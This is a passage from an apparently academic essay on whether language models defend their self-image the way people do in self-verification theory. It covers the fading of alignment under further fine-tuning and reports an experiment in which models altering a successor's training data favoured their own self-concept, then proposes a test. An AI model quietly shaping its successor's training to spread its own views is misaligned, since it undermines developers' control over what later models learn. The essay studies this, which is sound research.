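where the constant is the same for both. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as much. The model then seems to return to its pretrained behaviour, when it has really just lost the smaller lesson faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

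They also report experiments in which models' good behaviour declined quickly under further fine-tuning, then levelled off near the pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. But the theory treats the model as if it had learned all its data together, so the order of training makes no difference. Tice and colleagues found, however, that text near the end of training had much more influence than similar text spread throughout it.

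Even if the theory is right, it describes a pull towards everything in the pretraining text, including recipes and football reports as well as stories about AI, rather than the defence of a self-image. A self-description that developers add late, with relatively little data, should be among the first things lost. Swann expects people to defend the self-views they rely on most, but on this theory, how well a self-description persists depends only on how much text the model learned it from.

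### How a model could come to live with its own opinions

In human relationships, people learn what someone thinks of herself and treat her accordingly. Most chatbots start each conversation afresh, so a user's opinion in one has no effect on the next. This changes when a model works as an agent with a memory. For example, an agent might wrongly write in its notes that it is bad at estimating costs. It reads the notes before each job and passes every estimate to a colleague. The colleague learns to expect this and stops asking it for estimates, so nothing corrects the note. The false self-description survives for the same practical reason that Ruth's does, although the agent is only following its notes.

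A model that trains on its own output, as in consistency training, could create a similar loop. Models that help build their successors may be an even stronger case, because they can influence the next model's self-image. Hao and Ho taught models different meanings of "I", then let them adjust the training examples for a successor. The examples came in six equal groups, each teaching one meaning. The altered models raised the group that matched their own meaning to half of the total in 67% to 88% of their answers.

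Unlike a student, who can only try to persuade a roommate to see her as she sees herself, these models could have put their view directly into another model. The unaltered models also raised one of the groups 67% of the time, so wanting to change the mix is not informative in itself. It is more informative that the altered models so consistently picked their own meaning. The choices were hypothetical and the meanings neutral, so the results do not show whether a model would pass on a poor opinion of itself.

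### A direct test

No published study appears to have given a model an unfavourable self-view and then let it choose between a critic and an admirer. Hao and Ho's experiment comes closest, and their method would provide the first step. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on statements that it is bad at estimating how long recipes take, and another on statements that it is good at this. They would remove statements about how the model feels or what feedback it wants, so that the training didn't teach it which evaluator to choose. A poor sense of cooking times is harmless, and the researchers could check it against real recipes. Both copies would need to be equally good at the task, since otherwise the critic might be right about one of them.

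Each copy would then read two short reviews of its estimates, one favourable and one unfavourable, and request the full version of one. Researchers would vary the order and wording of the reviews. Evidence of self-verification would be that the copy with the unfavourable self-view chooses the unfavourable review more often than the other copy does, and preferably more than half the time.

That result could mean either that the model was seeking confirmation or that it was judging the reviewers by whether they agreed with it. Three further measurements would help separate these explanations.

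| Situation | If the model judges reviewers by agreement | If the model seeks confirmation of its self-view |
|---|---|---|
| The reviews concern another model that it has learned is bad at the task | It prefers the critic just as strongly | It has a weaker preference for the critic, or none |
| The admirer has a proven record of accuracy | It wants the admirer's review | It still prefers the critic |
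| A user praises its cooking times in passing and asks for something else | It gets on with the request | It corrects the user first |

To check for role-play, researchers could tell an unaltered copy to play a character who is bad at estimating cooking times. If this copy behaved the same way, the fine-tuned copy might also be predicting what such a character would do.

They would also need to train several copies of each kind, which Hao and Ho did not do.

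The same set-up could test whether choosing feedback helps a self-view persist. Researchers could fine-tune some copies of the model on reviews those copies had requested and others on reviews picked at random, repeat this several times, and compare how long the unfavourable self-view lasted in each group. Unlike Swann and Read's experiments, this would follow the whole cycle.
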